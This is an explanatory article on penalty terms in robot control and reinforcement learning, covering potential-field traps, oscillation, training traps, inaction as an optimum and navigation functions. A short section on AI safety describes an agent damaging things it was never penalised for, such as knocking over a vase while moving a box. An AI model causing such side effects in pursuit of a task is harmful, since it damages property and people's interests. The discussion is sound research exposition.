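# Penalties for forbidden outcomes: local minima, oscillation and inaction in robots and AI agents

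## How a penalty enters an objective, and three ways an agent can get stuck

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is any machine or program that chooses actions, and a penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from the agent's score when it does something the designer wants to prevent. Roboticists have used penalties to steer machines away from obstacles since the 1980s, and AI researchers now attach them to side effects, collisions, errors and broken rules. The method is simple and often works, but sometimes the agent avoids the forbidden outcome by no longer doing anything useful.

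A delivery robot has reached a garden wall. The customer's door is four metres straight ahead, on the other side, and the wall ends three metres to the robot's left, where the pavement is clear. The robot's controller adds the distance to the door to a penalty that rises steeply near any solid object, and it moves the robot a little in whichever direction lowers the sum. At this spot, every direction raises the sum. Moving forward adds more penalty than it saves in distance, moving back adds more distance than it saves in penalty, and moving sideways only adds distance. The robot stays there permanently, because going round the wall would first take it to a spot five metres from the door. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to places where the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacles balance, as they commonly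 do inside a U-shaped wall or in a narrow corridor.

### The vocabulary

The robot's *state* is everything about its present situation that affects what happens next. For the delivery robot this is its position, and for a faster machine it also includes heading and speed. An *action* is something the robot can do in a given state, such as turning a wheel. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "move in whichever direction lowers the cost" or "stand still". The *forbidden set* contains the states or outcomes that the designer wants the agent never to reach, which for the delivery robot means every position that touches the wall.

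Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, adds some terms of its own. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value function* gives the best return obtainable from each state. Gammelli and colleagues point out that value can differ sharply from immediate reward. In the wall example, the end of the wall is farther from the door in a straight line than the spot where the robot is stuck, but it has a higher value because the remaining path to the door is shorter. A robot that moved toward higher-value states would go around the wall. The stuck robot instead uses straight-line distance to the door plus a penalty for being near the wall,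 which contains no information about where the wall ends.

We can picture that measure as a landscape in which height represents cost. When the landscape is defined over positions, roboticists call it a potential field. The *gradient* at a point gives the direction and steepness of the steepest climb, and the robot goes downhill by moving against it. A *local minimum* is a point lower than everything near it but higher than some point farther away. The gradient there is zero, so it gives the robot no direction to move in.

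The gradient can also be zero at a *saddle point*, which is stable in some directions and unstable in others. If a round pillar replaces the wall, push and pull still cancel at a point directly behind the pillar, but the smallest drift to the left or right grows, and the robot slides around the pillar. A robot may slow down near a saddle point, but almost every path leaves it, whereas a local minimum traps the robot.

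Robotics and control engineering minimise cost, while reinforcement learning maximises reward. Bertsekas includes a short list of equivalent terms in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where a reward is the opposite of a cost. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues prove that multiplying every cost by −1 and maximising instead of minimising leaves the best policies unchanged for any objective that is linear in the step-by-step costs, such as an ordinary or discounted sum. A local minimum of cost is therefore a local maximum of reward, so the term "local minimum" can be used for both.

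### The general form, and why AI safety adopted it

Nearly every penalty method has the same shape:

objective = task term − λ × penalty

The *penalty weight* λ sets how many units of task reward one unit of penalty cancels. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 and each scrape against a wall is one unit of penalty. With λ = 100, one scrape cancels the reward from ten deliveries. An engineer who works with costs instead of rewards would write the same objective as task cost + λ × penalty.

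It is clear what the penalty should cover for a robot among obstacles, but AI safety research turned to penalties because it is hard to specify everything an agent should avoid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning, describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such thing. Anything left off the list has zero weight in the objective, so even a tiny gain on the task outweighs damaging it.

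One remedy is to penalise change to the environment in general. An *impact regularizer* penalises the agent for how far it moves the world from a baseline, often the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the appeal by splitting a reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers know the task well, since they build the agent to do it. The environment part has to cover everything else, and there a rough general penalty may be better than a long but incomplete list of specific penalties. However, unlike a penalty for touching walls, which leaves the agent free to cross open pavement, a penalty for changing the world can fall on changes that the task requires.

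### A price and a limit

A penalty lets the agent do the forbidden thing if the task reward outweighs the penalty. A *constraint* rules out any policy that exceeds a set limit, such as one scrape per thousand trips, however well that policy does the task. Setting the penalty weight λ to 100 doesn't fix the scrape rate, which still depends on how much time careful driving adds, how crowded the pavement is and how large the reward for a delivery is.

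For convex problems, roughly those whose landscape is a single bowl, there is a penalty weight that gives the same solution as a given limit under standard conditions, though designers seldom know it in advance. For other problems, such a weight may not exist. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example that can be checked by hand. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight λ means minimising cos x + λ sin x instead. For every λ below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For every λ above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is as large as it can be. At λ = 1, the two ends tie. No weight gives π/6, because the curve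 bulges upward between the ends and its lowest points can only be at the ends.

So a designer who increases λ gradually may see the solution jump from ignoring the requirement to overdoing it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences, where there is no clear threshold and some trading is acceptable, and object to them only where a requirement is non-negotiable. That division seems right, but designers then have to decide which of their wishes are requirements, which they can put off doing when they use a weighted sum.

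### Three ways to get stuck

An agent under a penalty can stand still for three different reasons, and each calls for its own repair.

The delivery robot is in a *trap in the environment*, where an agent that follows a local rule stops somewhere other than the goal. The robot gets stuck because its rule uses only the slope of the objective at its current position. Going around the wall would end with a much better score on the objective than staying put. The remedy is better planning, since a planner that searches a map would find the route without any change to the objective.

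In a *trap in training*, each point in the landscape is now a whole policy, and its height is the return that the policy earns. A learning algorithm moves through this landscape by small adjustments, and it can settle on a bad policy that it leaves slowly or never, even though other policies score higher under the same objective. For example, a delivery robot that scrapes a few walls in its first week of practice, before it has ever completed a delivery, may learn to stay in the depot because moving has only lost it points.

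A standard test problem has this structure. An underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain the momentum to climb out. It earns 100 points for reaching the top, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the acceleration. Even 500 steps at full throttle would lose only 50 points, so the climb is well worthwhile. But *GEP-PG* (Colas et al., 2018) points out that until the car has reached the top, the least bad policy in its experience is not to accelerate at all. Learning succeeds only if the car reaches the top by chance soon enough.

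Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) give more recent evidence in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid by probing, and any step off the path sent them back to the start. Reaching the end gave a reward of 1. Without a penalty, five kinds of neural network with a memory succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of runs, and one without a memory succeeded in 6 percent. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. This didn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs the penalty, but the success rates of all six networks fell to zero. The networks settled into states where they avoided the penalty but earned no reward.

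The remedy in such a case is a better training method. In the same experiment, the researchers tested two versions of a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, and with either one the five networks with a memory recovered to between 13 and 59 percent. Success was still worthwhile despite the penalty, but the penalty had stopped the agents from discovering that it was possible. The network without a memory stayed at or near zero because, although the bonus got it moving, it could not retain what it found.

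*Inaction as the optimum* is the case in which doing nothing scores highest under the objective as written. Suppose that one delivery trip in twenty ends in a scrape that no driving skill can prevent, so a trip scores 10 − λ/20 on average. With λ = 100 the average is 5 and the robot should go out, but with λ = 300 it is −5 and the robot does better to stay at the depot, which scores 0. A better planner or longer training would only make the robot settle on staying there sooner. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether that waste is toxic or harmless, like oxygen. The plant does not run if λ is high, and it runs but may release poison if λ is low. The designer needs a different objective, in this case one that distinguishes oxygen from toxic waste.

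An objective's discount factor can make it favour inaction. Georgiev and colleagues describe six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. Each step taken from position x costs x + 1, and an agent at 0 can also stay there at a cost of 1 per step. Reaching the goal from 0 costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while the cost of staying grows without limit, so without discounting the agent should go. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying for ever costs a total of 10 and reaching the goal about 11.4, so the best policy is to stay. At 0.95 the totals are 20 and about 13.1, and the best policy is to go to the goal. Georgiev and colleagues liken the danger to a robot caught in a local minimum of a potential field. A better search could free a robot stuck at a wall, but it would not move this agent, because staying is the best policy under its objective.

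### Telling the cases apart

An agent's behaviour alone does not identify the cause. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, shows this on a grid of 25 squares. The goal, eight steps from the start, gives a reward of 10, and a pit four steps away normally gives a penalty of 10. Students change the pit's reward to +5, train the agent and watch it head for the pit. The goal is still the better destination. With the tool's discount factor of 0.95, the route to the goal is worth 6.38 from the start and the route to the pit about 4.0. The agent heads for the pit because it has not explored enough. If the pit's reward is more than about 7.77, the pit becomes the best destination, and an agent that heads for it has learned its objective correctly. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the first calls for a change to the training and the second for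 a change to the reward.

Jueng can tell exactly whether the training or the objective is the problem because a computer can work out the best policy for 25 squares. Nobody can do that for a robot in a city or a program that writes software. A designer can still keep the objective fixed, change the training method and measure the result by the original score, without any exploration bonus. If the score rises, the agent had been stuck in a training trap. If several methods all produce an agent that stands still, the objective is more likely to be the problem, though there may still be a better policy that none of the methods found.

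## How attraction and repulsion cancel in a potential field

The delivery robot stuck at the garden wall uses a method that Khatib developed for robot arms at Stanford University and described in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986). At the time, a planner normally worked out a collision-free path and passed it to the motors. The planner's cycle was several orders of magnitude slower than a typical robot's reactions, which was too slow for an arm that had to avoid a moving object. Khatib therefore moved collision avoidance into the fastest part of the controller, a loop that ran 225 times a second. This loop was too fast to include a search for a path, but it could evaluate a formula for the goal's pull and the obstacles' push.

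### Khatib's construction

Let p be the robot's position and g the goal. The attraction is a bowl centred on the goal:

attraction = ½ k |p − g|²

Here |p − g| is the distance to the goal and k sets the strength. The slope of the bowl gives a pull of k|p − g| toward the goal, so the pull grows with distance, as in a spring. For the repulsion, let ρ be the distance to the nearest point of the obstacle and ρ₀ a cut-off distance:

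repulsion = ½ η (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² when ρ ≤ ρ₀, and 0 beyond

The constant η plays the same role as the penalty weight λ. The repulsion rises without limit as the robot nears the surface. At the cut-off, both the repulsion and its slope are zero, so the push starts smoothly. Khatib bases the cut-off on the robot's speed and braking ability, because a fast robot has to start reacting sooner.

With several obstacles, the repulsions add up, and the robot moves down the gradient of the total potential. Khatib applies the gradient as a force and adds damping so that the arm settles, while the textbook version in Gammelli and colleagues takes small steps downhill. *FACA* (2025), a method for steering many robots through a shared space, still starts from these formulas but adds a roundabout effect because the plain field often leaves robots stuck.

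### A point and a wall

A small example shows when the robot gets stuck. Put the start at (0, 0), the goal at (10, 0) and a point obstacle at (5, 0), exactly in the way. Let k = 1, and to keep the numbers round, let the repulsion be 72/r, where r is the distance to the obstacle, with no cut-off for now:

cost = ½[(x − 10)² + y²] + 72/r

As the robot moves along the straight line toward the obstacle, the pull forward is 10 − x and the push back is 72/(5 − x)². At the start the pull is 10 and the push is only 2.88, so the robot sets off. At x = 2 both are 8, and the robot stops. At x = 3 the pull would be 7 and the push 18.

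Whether the robot stays at (2, 0) depends on the sideways curvature of the cost, which is positive if the cost curves upward and negative if it curves downward. The attraction contributes +1, from the term ½y². The repulsion contributes −72/r³ = −72/27 = −8/3, which is negative because a sideways step takes the robot farther from the obstacle. The total is 1 − 8/3 = −5/3, so (2, 0) is a saddle point, like the spot behind the round pillar. If the robot's speed equals the slope, a small sideways offset doubles about every 0.4 time units.

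If a long wall at x = 5 replaces the point, and the repulsion is 72/d, where d is the distance to the wall, the pull and the push at (2, 0) are still both 8, because the wall is three units away. But a sideways step no longer takes the robot farther from the obstacle, so the repulsion adds nothing to the sideways curvature, leaving the +1 from the attraction. The cost also curves upward in the forward direction, by 1 + 144/27, or about 6.3. The saddle point has become a local minimum, and a robot that starts anywhere on this side of the wall ends up there.

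Changing the penalty weight moves the point where the robot gets stuck but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 6 instead of 72, the robot stops at x = 4, one unit from the wall. With a weight of 250, the forces balance at the starting point, (0, 0), so the robot never moves.

The point obstacle causes a different problem once the robot has passed it. At the goal, the obstacle still pushes the robot with a force of 72/25 = 2.88, so the robot rolls past the goal and comes to rest at about x = 11.6. The objective is about 12.2 there, compared with 14.4 at the goal. This is the only minimum of the objective, so a better search method would also take the robot there instead of to the goal.

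Khatib's cut-off fixes this. With η = 864 and ρ₀ = 4, the push at a distance of 3 is 864 × (1/3 − 1/4)/9, which is again 8. The saddle point stays at (2, 0), but the goal is now out of the obstacle's range, so the robot stops on it. The fix doesn't work if the goal is within range of an obstacle, which is common for a delivery robot because most doors are set in walls. *The Bulldozer Technique* (Baziyad, Al Shohna and Rabie, 2025) lists such unreachable goals among the known problems of potential fields, alongside local minima.

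### Why flat obstacles trap and round ones do not

The point and the wall are two cases of one rule. Suppose the pull and the push balance, each with strength F, at a distance R from the goal. If the robot takes a small step s sideways, its distance from the goal grows by about s²/(2R), and the attraction term rises by about F × s²/(2R).

The robot is also standing on a *level curve* of the penalty, a line along which the penalty is constant. If that curve bends around the obstacle with radius C, the same step takes the robot outside it by about s²/2C, and the penalty falls by F × s²/2C. Altogether:

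change in cost ≈ ½ F s² (1/R − 1/C)

The balance point is a trap if the penalty's level curve there is flatter than the circle around the goal, meaning that its radius of curvature C is larger than the circle's radius R. The potential then rises on both sides of the point. For the point obstacle, C is 3 and R is 8, so the balance point is a saddle point rather than a trap. A straight wall has an infinite C, so it traps the robot at any R.

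Volpe (1990), in *Real and Artificial Forces in the Control of Manipulators*, gives the same rule and observes that a round obstacle never traps a robot in this way. The goal lies beyond the obstacle, so the circle around the goal is always larger than the one around the obstacle. But Khatib's penalty follows the shape of the obstacle, so a box has flat level curves along its sides and a trap on the side away from the goal. A designer could enclose the box in a circle, but for a long box that would close off a lot of free space.

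Volpe's compromise is a penalty whose level curves follow the box near its surface and become round farther out. In *Manipulator Control with Superquadric Artificial Potential Functions*, Volpe and Khosla (1990) tested it on a real arm, which avoided the obstacles. The guarantee against local minima covers a single obstacle in an attractive potential with round level curves. With several obstacles, the summed repulsion can have level curves that are flat or curve inward in places, even if each obstacle is round.

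The bowl also has to be round. Suppose a designer weights sideways error three times as heavily as forward error, changing the attraction to ½[(x − 10)² + 3y²]. At (2, 0) the forces still balance, but the sideways curvature is now 3 − 8/3 = +1/3, so even the point obstacle traps the robot. *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for navigation functions, which are fields built to have a single minimum. The paper's fields work if the bowl is not too stretched and the obstacles are not too flat, or if the goal is far from every obstacle relative to the obstacles' size.

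### Dead ends and doorways

In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) drew on their experience of steering a mobile robot with virtual forces. They identified four faults they considered inherent in the method: getting trapped, failing to pass through doorways, oscillating beside obstacles and oscillating in narrow passages.

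The usual trap is a dead end, such as the inside of a U. There the level curves of the penalty bend toward the robot, so the side walls push it back to the middle whenever it drifts, and the only way out leads away from the goal. In one example, Baziyad and colleagues divide the area into square blocks and average the cost over each one. A block inside the U averages 38.8, and its eight neighbours range from 40.4 to 96.5. The goal's block, at 5.6, is three rows away, on the other side of the U's closed end.

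At a doorway, both sides of the frame push on the robot. The sideways parts of the two pushes cancel and the backward parts add up, so the robot is pushed straight back even though the opening is wide enough to drive through. If two posts stand at (5, 1) and (5, −1) in the earlier example, each with a repulsive potential of 72/r, their combined push reaches 55 just in front of the gap, while the pull toward the goal is less than 6. The posts would have to be at least about 5.7 units apart for even a robot with no width to pass between them.

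If the repulsion cut off at a short distance, the middle of the doorway would stay free. But the cut-off distance has to be long enough for the robot to stop or turn in time, so a fast robot may need one so long that the repulsion blocks the doorway.

### Oscillation

Koren and Borenstein's robot, CARMEL, weighed about 125 kilograms and had a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. In their controller, the goal's pull was constant and an obstacle's push was inversely proportional to the square of its distance. For these tests they switched off the robot's sensors and entered the obstacles into its map by hand. Every run therefore had the same obstacles, while the real motors and computer produced realistic delays.

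They first chose f, the ratio of repulsion to attraction, which corresponds to the penalty weight. They drove CARMEL at top speed straight at an obstacle 40 centimetres wide and looked for the smallest ratio at which it got past. This was about 0.8 on average, and they kept that value for the other runs.

Then they sent CARMEL down two corridors in which the left wall jutted inward after four metres. In the wide corridor, the robot shifted its path smoothly. In the narrow one, the same change in the wall made it swing from side to side until it hit something, partly because of the repulsion meant to prevent collisions.

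The explanation lies in the time the robot takes to respond. CARMEL's computer issued a new command every T = 0.065 seconds, and the steering took effect with a lag of about τ = 0.3 seconds. Let V be the speed, and let N be the change in the commanded heading, in radians, for each metre that the robot moves sideways. N measures how steep the field is. Koren and Borenstein derive this condition for stable motion:

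N × V × (T + τ) < 1

A robot heading one degree too far toward a wall drifts sideways a little before a correction takes effect. If that drift changes the commanded heading by less than one degree, the error dies out, but if the change is larger, the robot overcorrects and swings wider each time.

In the middle of a corridor, the condition becomes

L³ > 4W²V(T + τ)f

where L is the distance from the midline to either wall and W is the robot's width. If we take W to be 0.8 metres, the diameter of CARMEL's ring of sensors, then L has to exceed 0.84 metres. CARMEL at full speed needed a corridor about 1.7 metres wide, more than twice its own width.

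Reducing f would make a narrower corridor safe, but 0.8 was already the lowest value that kept the robot from hitting an obstacle head-on. Beside a single wall, stability instead requires f to be above a certain value, because a stronger push holds the robot farther out, where the field is less steep. That value rises as the target gets closer to being directly behind the wall. In one run, CARMEL was travelling fairly straight along a wall and began to oscillate when it reached a break in the wall, with the target 20 degrees from the perpendicular. By the formula, stability at that angle requires f to be at least 3.8, but a corridor two metres wide allows at most 1.3, so no single penalty weight satisfies both conditions at that speed.

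Oscillation depends on a delay in the robot's response, whereas a local minimum is a feature of the cost surface and traps a robot however quickly it reacts. A robot that followed the gradient with no delay could never oscillate, because its cost would fall at every moment and it could not return to a place it had left. In the wall example, the cost surface has a second derivative of 6.3 in the forward direction at the trap, and the effect of delay depends on the robot's step size, h. The robot approaches the balance point smoothly when h is below about 0.16 and overshoots but settles when h is between 0.16 and 0.32. Above 0.32, each swing near the balance point is larger than the last.

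A robot trapped in a dead end may move back and forth, and Koren and Borenstein describe traps as producing cyclic behaviour. This can look like an oscillation caused by delay. An engineer can tell the two apart by slowing the robot down, which calms an oscillation caused by delay but doesn't free a robot from a trap.

It also explains why other researchers had missed the problem. Many of them worked in simulation, where a point can follow the field instantly, and others used real robots that moved slowly. One robot that Koren and Borenstein cite travelled at 0.4 feet (about 12 centimetres) per second. At that speed, CARMEL would have been stable in any corridor wider than 0.9 metres, barely wider than the robot itself. Koren and Borenstein gave up potential fields and developed the vector field histogram, which gave smooth motion with the same hardware and sampling time.

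### Getting out of a trap

Khatib acknowledged in 1986 that local minima could stop a robot short of its goal. He wrote that local procedures could get the robot out of some of them, but that limits would remain for complex tasks because the method uses only information about the robot's surroundings. Researchers have been devising procedures for escaping local minima since then.

Gammelli and colleagues mention the option of adding small random moves to the robot's motion. This works well at a saddle point, where any sideways push frees the robot. Escaping a trap is harder because the moves have to add up to a climb. Suppose the wall in the example ends three units to either side of the robot's line, and its penalty depends on the distance to the nearest part of the wall. The potential is 56 at the trap and rises to about 63 on the lowest route around the end of the wall. The robot has to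 climb that difference of about seven by chance, while the slope pulls it back after every move.

*Real-Time Path Planning in Unknown Environments Using a Virtual Hill* (Park, Lee and Son, 2005) presents a more directed method, the *virtual hill*. If the robot has moved less than a small set distance in a set time, the controller treats it as stuck and switches off the attraction to the goal. The controller then applies a new force that pushes the robot along the obstacle's outline, together with a mild pull toward the obstacle to keep it from wandering off. In experiments, a robot that could detect obstacles up to 1.5 metres away escaped a closed aisle in which the ordinary field had trapped it.

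Park and colleagues prove that the new field has no local minimum. The repulsion acts at right angles to the obstacle's outline and the new force acts along it, so the two can never cancel. But this proves only that the robot keeps moving. It could still circle an obstacle for ever, and whether it does depends largely on when the controller switches the attraction back on.

Baziyad and colleagues repair the field before the robot sets off. Their program finds any block, other than the goal's, with a lower average value than all eight of its neighbours, and raises that value. This often makes a neighbouring block the new low point, so the program repeats the step until no such blocks remain. In the U-shaped example, it raises the lowest block from 38.8 to 1,000, the next to 997.5, the next to 996, and so on, so that the values inside the U decrease toward the exit and lead the robot out. The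 program needs a map of the whole area, though, and a robot with such a map could also search it for a path.

Koren and Borenstein tried rules of thumb for escaping traps but dropped them because the resulting paths were likely to be longer than necessary. Instead, their local controller checked for signs of a trap and, when it found one, called on a global planner to search for a path. Khatib had recommended a similar approach, in which a planner sets a series of intermediate goals and the field guides the robot to each one. For the delivery robot, one intermediate goal beyond the end of the garden wall would be enough, because the pull would no longer point through the wall.

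### Recent methods that push away from the trap

Many newer controllers plan a few seconds ahead. In *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), the robot simulates a thousand or more random variations on its current plan, scores each one, and follows an average weighted toward the best-scoring ones. This lets it get around small obstacles. If the obstacle is large, every simulated path may end before the detour brings the robot closer to its goal than it already is, in which case staying put scores best.

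In *Towards Local Minima-free Robotic Navigation* (Fuke, Endo and colleagues, 2024), the remedy is to add a repulsion from the trap itself:

cost = distance to goal − α × distance to trap + collision penalty

Because the distances are not squared, the goal pulls with a constant strength of 1 and the trap pushes with a constant strength of α. Since the weight α is between 0 and 1, the two can't cancel in open space, and the goal remains the only minimum there. The robot moves outward along the face of a wall only while the push from the trap outweighs the part of the pull that draws it back to the middle. With α = 0.75, the value used in the experiments, this holds up to 1.13 times the trap-to-goal distance on either side.

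The simulations used 24 starting states for each of three obstacle widths. With the widest obstacle, ordinary MPPI reached the goal in 21 percent of runs. Tripling the planning horizon raised this to 42 percent, and the added repulsion raised it to 88 percent. A version that followed a path from a global planner succeeded every time, but each step took about twelve times as long to compute as with the repulsion.

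With the narrowest obstacle, the added repulsion wasn't needed because every method succeeded, and robots that used it took paths 23 percent longer than those that followed the planner. The controller also needed the trap's location in advance. When the researchers entered the wrong location, the robot failed to reach the goal.

The successor, *DRPA-MPPI* (Fuke, Endo and colleagues, 2025), finds the trap by itself. The controller predicts the robot's path for the next five seconds and examines the last second. If the predicted positions in that second are, on average, within 20 centimetres of the position at its start, the controller treats the robot as about to get stuck. It uses the average of those positions as the trap's location, adds the repulsion, and replaces the goal with a temporary target ten metres from the trap in the goal's direction. Once the robot is past the trap, the controller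 restores the original objective.

With the new method, the robot got around a U-shaped obstacle five metres wide, where ordinary MPPI failed even with a ten-second horizon. In 1,000 random scenes with large, irregular obstacles, the new method succeeded in 97.3 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for ordinary MPPI with the same five-second horizon and 84.3 percent with ten seconds. The new method took about 17 milliseconds per step, only slightly more than ordinary MPPI.

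Fuke and colleagues' proof that the robot gets around an obstacle covers only convex obstacles, which have no hollows. The few failures among convex obstacles came where neighbouring obstacles overlapped to form a pocket. All the tests were simulations in which the robot turned at the commanded rate without lag. They are good evidence that the method escapes local minima, but they can't show whether a heavy robot would oscillate as it switches between the two objectives.

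## Fields built to have no false minimum

In the late 1980s Elon Rimon and Daniel Koditschek, engineers then at Yale University, designed a field whose only minimum is the goal, whereas the virtual hill and the added repulsion start from a field with traps and work around them. A field like Rimon and Koditschek's can bring a robot to the goal from almost every starting point, though no smooth field can do so from every one.

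### Four conditions

Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, call such a field a *navigation function*. They treat the robot as a point in a bounded workspace and assume that the designer knows the position and size of every obstacle. The free space is the part of the workspace that the obstacles leave open. A function φ on the free space is a navigation function if

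- it is smooth,
- it has exactly one minimum, at the goal,
- its matrix of second derivatives is invertible wherever its slope is zero, and
- it equals 1 on every boundary, including the workspace's outer wall, and lies between 0 and 1 everywhere else.

The single minimum rules out traps, and the other conditions make the field safe to connect to a motor. Smoothness gives the robot a slope to follow at every point. Rimon and Koditschek go further and require a single formula with no separate cases, a preference they call "ideological". The condition on second derivatives makes each stationary point an isolated minimum, maximum or saddle point, so there is no line of points along which the robot could come to rest.

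The equal height of the boundaries prevents collisions even if the robot has momentum. Suppose the motors push the robot down the navigation function φ with a force equal to its slope, and add damping, which only removes energy. If the robot starts at rest where φ is 0.9, its kinetic and potential energy never total more than 0.9, so it cannot reach a boundary, where φ is 1. The slope of φ is also bounded, whereas Khatib's repulsion prevents contact only with a force that grows without limit, which no motor can supply.

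### A formula for round obstacles

Suppose the workspace is a disc and the M obstacles are smaller discs that touch neither one another nor the outer wall. Let γ = |p − g|² be the squared distance from the robot to the goal. For an obstacle with centre cⱼ and radius rⱼ, let

βⱼ = |p − cⱼ|² − rⱼ²

This is zero on the obstacle's edge and grows with distance from it. The outer wall has a similar term, β₀ = r₀² − |p|², which is zero at the wall. The product of all these terms, β, is zero on every boundary and positive in between. Rimon and Koditschek then define

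cost = γᵏ / β

This formula divides the attraction by a measure of clearance, instead of adding a repulsion to it as Khatib does. Its value is therefore exactly zero at the goal, no matter how close an obstacle is. In Khatib's additive field, an obstacle near the goal could shift the point where the robot comes to rest.

Two more steps turn the cost into a navigation function:

φ = (cost / (1 + cost))^(1/k) = γ / (γᵏ + β)^(1/k)

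The fraction compresses the range from zero to infinity into the range from 0 to 1. It always rises when the cost rises, so every minimum, maximum and saddle point stays where it was and keeps its type. At the goal, γᵏ is so flat that its second derivatives vanish, and taking the k-th root restores an ordinary bowl shape there.

The designer removes traps by raising k. For example, take two round pillars of radius 4 whose centres are 10 units apart, which leaves a gap 2 units wide. The goal lies on the line through the middle of the gap, 6 units beyond the pillars' centres. To keep the numbers simple, we leave out the outer wall. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of the cost, which turns the ratio into a difference. If the robot is on the middle line, a distance D short of the pillars' centres, then

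pull = 2k / (D + 6)

push = 4D / (D² + 9)

With k = 3, the pull and the push are both 0.4 at D = 9. The pull is stronger just beyond that point, and the push is stronger just inside it. A sideways step there also raises the cost, because the greater distance to the goal raises it more than the slightly larger clearance product lowers it. The robot is therefore trapped more than six units from the nearest pillar. With k = 4, the pull exceeds the push at every distance, and the robot drives through the gap.

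In the logarithm, k acts like the inverse of a penalty weight, so raising it weakens the penalty relative to the goal. The robot still can't hit a pillar, because the penalty is still infinite at the pillar's edge.

### Why a large enough k always works

The proof has two steps. At any stationary point other than the goal, pull and push cancel, which requires

k = √γ |∇β| / (2β)

where |∇β| is the steepness of β. Now choose a small margin ε and look only at the part of the free space where every βⱼ is at least ε. Distances there are limited and β is not close to zero, so the right-hand side has an upper bound. If k is above that bound, the equation has no solution there, and any remaining stationary points must lie in thin bands along the boundaries. The band along the outer wall contains none, because the wall's push and the goal's pull both point inward.

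The stationary points in the bands around the obstacles remain to be checked. From such a point, a small step parallel to the obstacle's edge can lower the cost. The obstacle is round and the goal lies outside it, so by the curvature rule its own push makes the cost fall along this step. Other obstacles can raise the cost, but close enough to the edge, the nearby obstacle's effect outweighs all the others. The designer can first choose ε small enough for the step to lower the cost, then choose k large enough for that ε. None of the stationary points near the obstacles is then a minimum, so the goal is the only minimum.

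### Why some starting points must fail

The stationary points near the obstacles are saddle points, and no better formula could remove them all. We can see why by picturing water rising slowly over the landscape φ and tracking the number of separate pools minus the number of dry areas surrounded by water.

At each minimum a new pool appears, and the number rises by one. At each saddle point, water arriving from two sides meets. Either two pools merge, or one pool closes a ring around a dry area, and in both cases the number falls by one. At each maximum, the last dry spot in a surrounded area goes under, and the number rises by one. Every boundary has height 1, so just below that level the water covers everything except thin strips along the obstacles and the outer wall. It forms one pool around M dry areas. Therefore

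minima − saddles + maxima = 1 − M

If a field has only one minimum, its number of saddle points equals the number of obstacles, M, plus the number of maxima. The field therefore has at least one saddle point per obstacle.

A robot gets stuck at a saddle point if it starts exactly there or on one of the curves leading into it. Behind a single round pillar, that curve is the straight line through the pillar's centre and the goal. Such curves have no area, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of starting on one. A robot that starts very close to one is delayed. With the earlier point obstacle, an offset of a millionth of a unit takes about eight time units, or about 20 doublings, to grow to a full unit.

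Koditschek (1987) had already explored the topological limits on these fields in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*. When there is an obstacle, no smooth field can lead every starting point to the goal, whether or not the field is the slope of a cost. If one did, we could lay a loop of string around the obstacle and let each point follow the field. The loop would shrink to the goal without ever crossing the obstacle, which is impossible.

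A field that has breaks can avoid the limit. In *Smooth Feedback Motion Planning with Reduced Curvature*, Amiri and LaValle (2026) cut a known free space into triangles and give each one an arrow toward the next triangle on a shortest route to the goal. The arrows blend smoothly along each route. Where two neighbouring triangles lead around opposite sides of an obstacle, their arrows point away from the shared edge, so the field jumps there. Aligning each arrow with the next one reduced the total bending of the robot's path by an average of 91 percent compared with an earlier way of assigning the arrows. The method is practical only in two or three dimensions, because cutting up a space with more dimensions takes too much computation.

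### Other shapes

Few real obstacles are discs, but we can adapt a navigation function for discs to other shapes. Suppose we can smoothly stretch the real free space, like a rubber sheet, until every obstacle becomes a disc, and can smoothly undo the stretching. Giving each real point the disc function's value at the point it lands on then produces a navigation function for the real space. Stretching moves the saddle points but does not create new minima.

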